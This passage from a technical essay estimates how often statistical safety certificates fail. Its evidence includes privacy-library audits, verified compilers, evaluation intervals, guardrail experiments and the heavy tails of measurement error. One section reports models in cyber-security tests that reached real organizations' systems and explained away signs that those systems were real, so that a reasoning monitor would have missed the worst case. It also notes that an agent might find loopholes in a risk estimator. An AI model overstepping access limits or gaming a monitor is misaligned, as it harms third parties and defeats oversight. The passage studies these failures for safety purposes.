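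Random tests can also understate the errors that matter. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions will tend to find those that its learned objectives overrate, even if they are very rare in the test data. The one-in-a-million history in the example could be the first one such an agent chooses. Bengio and colleagues similarly ask, about their guardrail, how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

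## Experiments and software audits that test guarantees

The 1% used so far for a, the chance that some assumption is false, was only an illustration. Most values of h, the chance that the certificate is false when an assumption is false, came from invented faults. Researchers have gathered evidence on both from real software, though rarely in the same study. An audit looks for faults that the builders did not know about, so it mainly helps estimate a. An experiment that breaks an assumption on purpose sets a to 1 and measures h, but it does not measure how often the assumption fails on its own.

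### Privacy claims that depend only on a proof and its code

The best-documented audits concern differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Algorithms achieve it by adding random noise. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

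P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε is 0.21, then e^ε is 1.23, so including one person's data can make any result at most 23% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

This δ is part of the privacy claim. It allows for rare outputs that reveal more than ε permits, and it concerns the noise that the algorithm itself adds. It is different from the failure probability of a certificate, although Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, confusingly also call it a "failure probability". A privacy δ of 10⁻⁵ does not mean that anyone is 99.999% sure the software is private. Auditors choose their confidence level separately, and the review gives 95% and 99.999% as examples.

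Differential privacy is a useful test case because the proof covers every possible data set, without assuming i.i.d. sampling or realizability. No unlucky sample can make the claim false, so the sampling term is zero. The whole risk of a false claim is a·h, which comes from possible errors in the proof or the code.

Privacy guarantees have failed through errors in both analysis and implementation. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) mentions a training method with an incorrect privacy analysis, faulty random seeds, rounding errors, and wrong applications of the sparse vector technique, a standard tool with a valid proof. According to Annamalai and colleagues, researchers who checked implementations of that technique by hand found that most were not differentially private at all.

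### An audit with 200,000 trained models

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google team's audit of the public code for Backpropagation Clipping, a method of training neural networks with differential privacy. The team tested the developers' claim of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

They made a second data set by adding to MNIST one image with a false label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on each data set. For each model, they guessed whether the extra image had been in its training data, answering yes if the model's error score on that image was below 2.64. They had chosen the image and the threshold using preliminary models, which they left out of the final count to keep the test fair.

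The guess was yes for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and for 174 of those trained without it. If the privacy claim were true, a false-positive rate of 174 in 100,000 would allow a true-positive rate of at most about 216 in 100,000. To allow for chance, the auditors replaced the observed counts with cautious limits, at most 274 false positives and at least 4,491 true ones per 100,000. This gives

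ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

The paper reports an ε above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. At that level, one person's data could make some results 16 times more likely, while the developers had promised a factor of at most 1.23.

The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. The algorithm handles images in batches of 4,096, limits the influence of each image and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the batch size, because the training error is an average over the batch. But the values it limited had already been divided by the batch size, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the trained model considerably less accurate.

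Tramèr and colleagues put the probability that chance alone produced their result at less than 10⁻¹⁰. This figure also assumes correct code, and a mistake in an audit script is far more likely than one in ten billion. The audit has stronger support from what happened next: the auditors found the error in the code they were testing, and the developers agreed with them. The auditors estimated that 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

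One audit gives little information about a, especially because this system was an unusual choice. It appeared to outperform the previous best method by a factor of 30, which is a reason to suspect a bug. However, the auditors knew of two very similar mistakes in other privacy code.

### Thirteen violations in 12 libraries

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, made this kind of audit much easier to run and applied it to 12 open-source libraries. Their tool runs an algorithm on one data set and records every output of the routines that add noise. It then runs the algorithm on a data set that differs in one record, with the same random numbers, and makes those routines return the recorded outputs. Since the noisy results are identical, the rest of the program should behave identically. If it doesn't, private data have leaked into a part of the code that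 should not depend on them.

The tool also compares the inputs to the noise routines in the two runs. In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding one person changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is too small. The test detects this in two runs, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed at least 1,000 trained models. If the noise routines themselves are in doubt, an extended version runs each one many times and estimates its privacy loss from the outputs.

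Cebere and colleagues report 13 violations, which vary greatly in severity. Their summary table flags 8 of the 12 libraries.

| Library | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | prepares a cleaned copy of the data, then uses the original | one extreme value can swamp the noise |
| Synthcity | sets the noise to zero under certain settings | the program releases the true value |
| Private-PGM | assumes that one person can change a score by 2, when the maximum is 4 | one step can lose twice the intended privacy |
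| MOSTLY AI | charges for one noisy step where there can be two | the true ε can be twice the reported one |
| Opacus | uses the exact number of records, which should be private | a violation for small data sets |
| SmartNoise SQL | omits a logarithm when adding up privacy loss | the reported loss is too high, so users are safe |

The last row shows that a failed assumption does not always make the claim false. The SmartNoise SQL code does not match its theory, but the error makes the program fall back on more cautious formulas. The Private-PGM fault seems to have appeared when the code moved to a new package, since the original research code had the right value. A proof and a correct first version therefore do not protect against later edits. For Opacus, someone had reported a similar issue more than two years earlier.

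The auditors chose well-known Python libraries rather than a random sample of all software that carries a guarantee, so eight out of 12 doesn't estimate the failure rate of guarantees in general. The rate also depends on whether one counts libraries or algorithms, because a library with more algorithms has more chances to fail. The same table lists 21 algorithms and flags 10, but it leaves out several others in which the audit found no fault. The counts could also be too low, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation and their tool can miss faults that appear only with unusual data.

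However, selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If only 1% of such libraries had a fault of this kind, it would take a pool of about 800 to yield eight faulty ones, and the auditors would have had to know which ones to pick. For implementation error in privacy libraries, a is probably closer to tens of percent than to 1%.

The implications for the delivery robot are less clear. A script that counts violations is much shorter than a privacy library and doesn't have to work for every possible data set. But specialists maintain privacy libraries in public and many people use them, while a company's test script may have had only two readers.

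### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Much more reliable software exists. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. It comes with a computer-checked proof that if the translation succeeds and the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the translated program behaves as the source prescribes. In 2011, the developers of Csmith, a generator of random test programs, reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers. The wrong translations they found in CompCert came from its unverified parts.

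*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists everything a user must still trust. Unverified code first reads the source text and converts most of it into the form the proof covers. The proof also relies on a formal description of C, which may differ from the official standard or from what programmers expect. One short test program returned 3 where the standard requires 4, because CompCert used the wrong one of two variables with the same name.

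A user must also trust Coq, the program that checks the proof. Its developers have found about one critical bug in it a year. Coq probably still contains such a bug, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that one has let a false proof about CompCert through. Someone would have had to trigger the bug by accident, in a way that looked harmless to readers and affected only cases too rare for testing to reveal.

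Proofs of two separate programs may also fail to combine into one proof. The lead designer of seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own machine-checked proof, has argued that compiling it with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof, because the two projects may make different assumptions about the C language.

For a safety certificate, a machine-checked proof therefore reduces only one contribution to a. If the three usual assumptions each fail independently with probability 1%, cutting the chance of implementation error a hundredfold lowers a from about 3% to about 2%. Verifying more code after that would hardly help. Verification helps more when the initial chance of implementation error is larger, and the privacy audits suggest that it can be very large.

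The specification can also omit the requirement that the software violates. Verifying the test script would have caught the copied deliveries only if the specification had required each delivery to be a new one. A proof that the script correctly counts the violations in its log would still be valid if the log contained 100 deliveries, each recorded 100 times.

### Certificates tested on unfamiliar groups

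To measure h, a researcher has to break an assumption and count how often the certificate turns out false. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) did this for detectors that can decline to answer and leave the case to a person. One detects machine faults from sound, and another detects AI-generated images. The certificate guarantees, with δ = 10%, that the error rate among the cases the detector answers is below a chosen limit.

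Zhou and Wang split the same data in two ways. In random splits, the data for setting the detector's threshold and the data for testing it come from the same mixture, so they are exchangeable. In grouped splits, the test set includes only groups that were absent when the threshold was set, such as new types of machine or new image generators. For images, the genuine photographs appear in both sets. The table gives the share of trials in which the error rate exceeded the limit, using an exact bound for yes-or-no data.

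| Data | Error limit | Random splits | Grouped splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated groups | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Simulated groups | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Simulated groups | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| AI-generated images | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| AI-generated images | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Machine sounds | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% with three of four scoring methods |

With exchangeable data, Zhou and Wang counted 4 failures in 6,600 runs across all the experiments, where a δ of 10% would have allowed 660. The count was low partly because certified detectors often declined every case, and a detector that never answers cannot exceed its error limit.

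In the grouped splits, h ranged from 2% to 30%, and the highest value was three times δ. For images, h stayed below δ even though the assumption was false in every trial. The ratio of h to δ would be far larger if h stayed at 27% for a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁶, but the experiments used the same δ throughout, so they do not show how much a smaller δ would have lowered h.

The failures came from particular groups. For the image detector with a limit of 20%, the certificate never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three generators out of seven gives the three hardest, so the low average for images combines many harmless shifts with one that always breaks the certificate. The generators used in deployment are unlikely to be a random selection, since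 anyone who wants to pass off a fake will prefer a generator that fools the detector.

Zhou and Wang also tried a more cautious rule, which sets a separate threshold for each known group and uses the strictest. With the simulated groups and a limit of 10%, this rule cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the detector answered only 2% of cases instead of 62%. The rule still gives no guarantee for unseen groups.

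### Test questions that share a source

Language model evaluation provides a clean test of what happens when data are not independent. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, each of which yields many versions with different names and numbers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 of these problems, computed a model's score on them, and put an ordinary 95% interval around it, calculated as if the problems were independent. Qiu then checked how often the interval contained the model's score on the full set.

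The 95% interval contained the true value 99% of the time when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, but only 51% of the time when they came from 10. The interval was about 13.5 percentage points wide in both cases, even though the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. A reader could not have told from the reported interval that its failure rate in the second case was 49% instead of 5%.

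Qiu tested only 95% intervals, but the reported spread can be used to estimate what happens at smaller failure probabilities. An interval with a nominal failure probability of one in a million would be 2.5 times as wide. If the scores follow a normal curve, it would still miss the true score about 7% of the time when the problems came from 10 templates. Reducing the stated failure probability by a factor of 50,000 would reduce the real one by a factor of seven.

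Sharing a source does much less damage when the source has little to do with the outcome. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When Qiu took 40 tasks from a single project, the interval contained the score on all 500 tasks 83% of the time, compared with 95% when the tasks were drawn at random from the whole set. Differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variation in success on SWE-bench for a typical system, while differences between templates explained about three quarters of it on GSM-Symbolic.

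Correcting for the problem requires enough data. A standard remedy is to resample whole templates or projects instead of single questions. For problems from 10 templates, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score from 51% to 85%. For tasks from one project the share was 0%, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu instead estimated the effect of shared sources from other questions or from earlier systems' results, and widened the intervals accordingly. Between 93% and 98% of them then contained the true score. The same correction did not fully work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For 10 templates, only 76% of those intervals contained the true score.

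A correction can also restore the stated coverage without revealing which assumption failed. On a third set of problems, MATH-500, Qiu's formula repaired the intervals by treating the problems as if they shared sources. The real cause was a changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and keeping that mix fixed removed the shortfall in coverage.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar comparison of methods. When questions came in clusters, only one method, which modeled the clusters, produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

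These experiments give values of h for particular failures. There is also some evidence that evaluators make the mistake unprompted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points to published intervals for reading tests that were probably too narrow, because they were calculated without accounting for several questions referring to the same passage. This is evidence that a is above zero for published evaluations, but one example is not enough to estimate a rate.

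### The exploding bandit

Breaking an assumption may also do almost no harm. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small game based on a bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent chooses among ten arms, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, so each pull gives some information about all the arms. The game ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the reward from a single pull exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. The agent prefers the same high rewards that cause explosions.

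The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. The true list is always among them, so realizability holds, but the data are not i.i.d. because the agent changes its choices as it learns. Bengio and colleagues compared two guardrails in this game. The first has a theorem that allows for non-i.i.d. data. The second has a theorem that requires i.i.d. data and requires every theory to make different predictions, and neither condition held. Over 10,000 games at each setting, the second guardrail was about as cautious as the strictest version of the first, valid one. It blocked most pulls, and there were few explosions.

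The reason is probably how that guardrail chooses the theory it relies on. It multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and acts on the theory with the highest product. Suppose one theory has a 50% probability and predicts a 1% chance of an explosion, while another has a 2% probability and predicts a 60% chance. The products are 0.005 and 0.012, so the guardrail acts on the second theory and blocks the pull. This preference for theories that predict a high chance of harm does not depend on i.i.d. data, although the theorem's proof does.

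So h was small here, at least as measured by explosions. But the same caution lost the agent most of its reward, and a guardrail that blocked every pull would have prevented all explosions under any assumptions. Realizability also held in this game, unlike in the coin example, where the guardrail failed.

Bengio and colleagues also tested the guardrail with the valid theorem, which drops theories that fall below the cut-off α. Since each hidden list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate of harm was at least as high as the true chance much more often than the theorem guarantees.

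However, among pulls with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Its good overall average came from safer pulls. The h for dangerous actions is the one that matters for a guardrail, and an average over all actions can hide it.

Even a guardrail that had the true list did not prevent frequent explosions when it allowed pulls with up to a 10% chance of one. Twenty-five pulls, each with a 10% chance, would lead to an explosion 93% of the time. This happens without any assumption failing, because the limit applies to each pull, while the players of a real game would care about the risk over the whole game.

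### A simulation that was connected to the internet

One failure in 2026 was an accident. AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, often without the safeguards used in the public versions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or the partner that built the tests. In three incidents, models gained access to the systems of real organizations.

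Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A later Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth, which the first review missed because its search overlooked a set of transcripts. A check of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 gives neither a nor h, because 141,006 is the number of runs in which a model could have reached the internet, not the number of faulty set-ups, and the fourth incident came from outside that group. All four occurred in tests by the same partner, so they are also poor evidence about how often separate set-ups fail.

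The case is more informative about whether safeguards fail independently. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The false assumption that made the test look safe would therefore also have caused one of its safeguards to fail.

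## How often published figures and reviewed arguments turn out wrong

Software audits help estimate how often code departs from its proof, but they give much less information about how often people misjudge the world that the code measures. Published figures that someone later checked are better evidence of that, because scientists have long reported measurements with error ranges and forecasters have published ranges for quantities whose true values later became known.

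### Disagreements of five standard deviations

Scientists usually report a measurement as a value plus or minus an uncertainty, which is the standard deviation (σ) of its likely error. If errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than 5σ about once in 1.7 million comparisons. That rate is close to the delivery robot's certified δ of one in a million, so how often 5σ disagreements have actually occurred is a rough test of claims at that level.

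Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same sample or standard. For every pair of measurements of one quantity, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, Bailey calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

The denominator is the standard deviation the difference would have if the two errors were independent. The method doesn't require knowing the true value. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than 2σ, 5σ and 10σ, and includes an extra set of seven physical constants.

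| Field | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 5σ | Beyond 10σ | Fitted ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹% | infinite |

Disagreements beyond 5σ were between 35,000 and 210,000 times more common than the normal distribution predicts. The curves that fitted best were Student's t distributions, in which the chance of a disagreement larger than z falls roughly as 1/z^ν far from the center. With ν = 2, doubling z only cuts the chance to a quarter. In nuclear physics, the chance fell from 3.3% at 5σ to 0.9% at 10σ, whereas under a normal distribution it would have fallen by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

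Researchers judged the typical size of their errors fairly well and were wrong mainly about the rare large ones. Bailey argues that journals' preference for striking results could not have caused this pattern, because journals would have to reject millions of studies to publish one false 5σ result that arose by chance. If everyone had understated their uncertainties by the same factor, the errors would follow a wider bell curve without the heavy tails.

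In the explanation Bailey favors, scientists look for hidden errors by varying the apparatus, the time of day or the method of analysis and seeing whether the result changes. Such a check is more likely to reveal a large error than a small one, and each additional independent check makes large errors rarer. But the checks share people, equipment and theory, so few of them are truly independent. In 1996, a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50σ from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the cause, a wrong assumption about one component. In a cruder error, one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 for a water sample whose true value was about 31.

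The differences between fields come partly from what people expected to find. In the interlaboratory comparisons, nobody knew the right answer or the other laboratories' results, so nobody had a reason to recheck a surprising value before sending it in. In physics, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, describes how Robert Millikan and his students published consistent values for the electron's charge for a decade, all using a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The error came to light only after other groups tried a different method. Since measurements can agree and still be wrong, Bailey treats the observed tails as lower bounds.

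The best result came from six national laboratories measuring physical standards such as mass and length. Their ν was about 10, which Bailey translates into roughly 0.1% of results beyond 5σ, still more than a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, their ν was only about 2, so even excellent staff did not achieve light tails in every kind of work.

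### Constants, populations and energy

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that reported uncertainties for the fundamental constants were consistently too small. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one, which should happen 2% of the time. The actual share varied between about 10% and 40%, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999). In a 2002 book chapter with the same title as their 1986 paper, Henrion and Fischhoff mention six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why.

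Some experts do much better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether each was right. A team that certifies a system with δ = 10⁻⁶ gets almost no such feedback, since a correct certificate and a wrong one can look the same for years.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with new ones that were at least four times as precise. Across 340 pairs, the new value differed from the old one by more than two reported standard deviations in 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the data set, and by more than four in about 5%. Under a normal distribution, differences of more than four standard deviations would be about 700 times rarer.

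Forecasts were worse in Shlyakhter's analysis of United Nations population projections for 1985 and US government projections of energy use in 1990. The energy projections made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were about as large relative to those ranges as before.

### Widening the range

Shlyakhter turned this record into a correction. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the reported one. If t were always 1, errors would follow the normal distribution. Shlyakhter instead assumes that t varies from case to case and is never below 1, with probability density

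f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × e^(−(t−1)²/(2u²)) for t > 1

The parameter u measures how badly people in a field tend to understate their uncertainty. The chance that an error exceeds x reported standard deviations is then an average over all values of t:

S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) × P(|N| > x/t) dt

where N is a standard normal variable. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, a quick approximation is e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)). Past data fit best with a u of about 1 for measurements and about 3 for population and energy forecasts.

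To correct a new range, one estimates u from similar past cases and stretches the range by a factor Z. Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, give the rule for a reference value R with lower and upper limits L and U:

new lower limit = R − Z(R − L)

new upper limit = R + Z(U − R)

A 95% range must be widened by a factor Z, which is 1.9 when u = 1 and 4.1 when u = 3. The United Nations projected that France would have 58.9 million people in 2005, with a range of about 58.0 to 59.7 million. Widening that range by the u = 3 factor of 4.1 gives 55.2 to 62.1 million.

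The same reasoning applies to a stated failure probability of one in a million, which for a normal distribution corresponds to 4.9 standard deviations on each side. The table compares Shlyakhter's curves with a Student's t distribution with ν = 2, which is typical of Bailey's data.

| True distribution of errors | Actual failure rate of a "one in a million" range | Widening for a true 5% | Widening for a true 10⁻⁶ |
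|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Shlyakhter, u = 1 (measurements) | 2% | 1.9 | about 3 |
| Shlyakhter, u = 3 (forecasts) | 16% | 4.1 | about 8 |
| Student's t, ν = 2 | 4% | 2.2 | about 200 |

The curves all put the actual risk behind a stated one in a million at several percent, and they give similar corrections for a 95% range. But they differ enormously on how to reach a true one in a million, and a few hundred past cases are too few to show which is right that far into the tail. Shlyakhter's choice of data also favors the lighter tail. The analysis left out every error above ten reported standard deviations, to rule out major mistakes in the old measurements. Shlyakhter and Kammen excluded 31 countries for extreme errors, up to 300 standard deviations, which they attributed to migration (often of war refugees), unreliable censuses and politically motivated reporting. A safety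 margin needs to cover unsuspected errors like these, so Bailey's heavier tails are the better guide to rare failures.

Widening a range still corrects an overconfident figure better than multiplying its probability. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, a move of about 20 standard deviations under the usual models. A normal distribution gives that a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸. A once-in-a-century trading day has a probability of about 1 in 25,000, which corresponds to about four standard deviations. Widening the model's standard deviation fivefold would therefore have made the crash a once-in-a-century event. Getting the same result by multiplying the probability would have taken a factor of more than 10⁸³, which nobody would choose in advance.

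Even so, no single factor corrects the whole distribution. Under the fivefold correction, prices would move by more than one original standard deviation on 84% of days, compared with 32% under the original model. Shlyakhter and Kammen also found that a normal curve with a larger standard deviation still fitted their data poorly.

Widening an error range also works only for some kinds of error. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers understood the physics but had treated lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, as inert. If we read their prediction as a 95% range centered on 6, Shlyakhter's factor for forecasts would have raised the upper limit to 14.2 megatons, just below the actual yield. Lord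 Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, but it is about 4.5 billion. His range would have had to be about 450 times as wide to include the true age. It covered errors in temperature and heat conduction, but not the radioactive heat missing from his theory.

If a certificate rests on 10,000 episodes with an observed violation rate of 2%, the standard deviation of the rate is 0.14 percentage points, and the Hoeffding margin of 2.63 points is about 19 standard deviations wide. With ν = 2, an error larger than this margin would still occur about 0.3% of the time, nearly 3,000 times the stated δ. Running more episodes shrinks the standard deviation but not a bias in the test, such as the difference between summer and winter, so a multiple of the standard deviation is a poor allowance for bias in a very large test. Bailey's data contain a hint of this problem. Among measurements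 of nuclear lifetimes, stated uncertainties below 0.5% of the value were too small by nearly a factor of two, while larger ones were about right.

### Retractions and slips

A safety argument involves more than measurements, and there is less evidence on how often whole arguments turn out wrong. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a guide. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 papers (6.3 × 10⁻⁵) in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Other researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 62% of retractions from 1982 to 2002 were due to honest error instead of misconduct. If the same split applies to the modelled rate, the rate for honest errors would be 0.0006 to 0.006.

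Retraction requires a flaw that is both serious and noticed, so the retraction rate is a minimum for the rate of serious flaws. Counting every mistake gives a much higher figure. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues think that people who assess risks are more careful, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, an argument with 30 such calculations would have about a 3% chance of containing a mistake. Most of these mistakes would not change the conclusion, so a rate for those that do would be far more useful.

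### Mathematics and cryptography in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an obsolete citation.

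The error rate depends on what one counts. One sign error in 722 manuscripts gives a rate of 0.14%, three withdrawals give 0.4%, and 17 manuscripts with corrections of any kind give 2.4%. The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a faulty step, so their failures were not independent, just as many certificates can share a faulty test script. The true rate is probably higher, because all of these problems came to light within a day, through what Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* describes as an internal audit. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors in some proofs,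 possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without a Lean check.

Long expert review can miss a flaw. HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. It had gone through two rounds of expert review over two years when an AI model, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that breaking the smallest version takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, so the designers' estimate was about 67 million times too high. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, and its designers withdrew it.

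HAWK was a riskier case than most. One of its designers, Léo Ducas, said that the team had knowingly pushed for maximum efficiency and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The security of such a scheme also rests on an unproven belief that a certain problem is hard, and the review is meant to find flaws before anyone relies on the scheme. We therefore can't estimate from HAWK how often reviewed arguments fail, but it is good evidence that two years without a successful attack can mean that nobody has yet looked hard enough in the right place.

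### What counts as a comparable case

None of these records exactly fits a certificate that relies on a short, well-known theorem, such as Hoeffding's inequality, and on code that other people have checked. The 722 manuscripts are the closest match for the theorem, but they were new, difficult and mostly unread, while mathematicians have used and re-proved Hoeffding's inequality since 1963. The chance of an error in the theorem is therefore far below 0.14%. The retraction figures are also too pessimistic for a proof of a few lines, because they come from biomedical papers with long chains of evidence. For the code, the audits of privacy libraries are more relevant than anything in this section, and careful checking should bring the risk well below what those audits found.

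The remaining risk is that the test does not match the real world, and checking the theorem and the code gives no protection against that. Bailey's data are the best guide to this risk, because a hidden bias in a measurement and a flaw in a test's sampling are the same kind of mistake. In both cases the statistics are right for a situation that differs from the real one. The certificate is also partly a forecast, since it describes how the system will behave after the test, and forecasts had the worst record.

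These records may overstate the danger. The Castle Bravo and Kelvin predictions are famous because they were wrong, and nobody has counted the comparable predictions that were right. When two measurements disagree, only one may be wrong, so the error rate for a single measurement is somewhat lower than the rate in the table. Some errors also make the system look more dangerous than it is, and these cannot make its certificate false. If errors in each direction were equally likely, this would halve the risk.

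Errors that survive checking are probably more likely to make a robot look safe than unsafe. Bailey observes that researchers go to great lengths to find a mistake before they publish a result that contradicts expectations. A team whose robot unexpectedly fails a safety test will search the test for bugs, while a team whose robot passes has less reason to.

Unnoticed errors push the estimate up further. The modeled retraction rate is 16 to 160 times the raw one, which suggests that finding errors depends heavily on who is looking. Biologists gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years, and the gap in the safety case for the RHIC collider went unnoticed for five years. Few outsiders will read a company's internal certificate. Counts of noticed errors probably overstate how often mistakes matter, because so many are trivial, but understate how many serious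 ones exist.

These records also measure something slightly different from a, the chance that an assumption is false. Taken literally, a is close to 1 for almost every certificate, because no test matches real use exactly. A 5σ disagreement reveals only failures large enough to put the true value outside the stated range, which corresponds to the product a·h. If a counts only failures large enough to matter, the records support a value between about 0.1% and 10%. The lower end fits tests like those of the best metrology laboratories, which share methods and compare results regularly. For a first test of a new system, when nobody has yet checked the results against real use, a value near 10% is more appropriate, and a could be higher still if no outsider has audited the code.

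The 1% used in the earlier examples is therefore a reasonable middle value, though the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish it from 0.5% or 3%. None of these fields has the evidence to support a rate below 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 certificates of some kind are false, someone would have to check about 3,000 of them against reality and find no failures. Showing that fewer than one in a million are false would require about 3 million checks, also with no failures.

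## Estimating and reducing doubt about the assumptions

Past errors suggest that a, the chance that an assumption fails badly enough to matter, is usually between 0.1% and 10%. A team also needs to know which assumptions about its own system are weak and what it can do about them. Aviation and nuclear engineers often work this out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The argument has a main claim, such as "the robot breaks the rule in fewer than 5% of deliveries". Narrower claims together imply the main one, and evidence such as test logs and code reviews supports them. A certificate and its δ would be one part of such a case.

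A safety case can include a statistical result without accounting for doubts about it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stationarity (conditions staying the same over time). Yet in its own example, it accepts a system because the estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, without including the chance that the estimate is wrong.

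### Doubts as part of the argument

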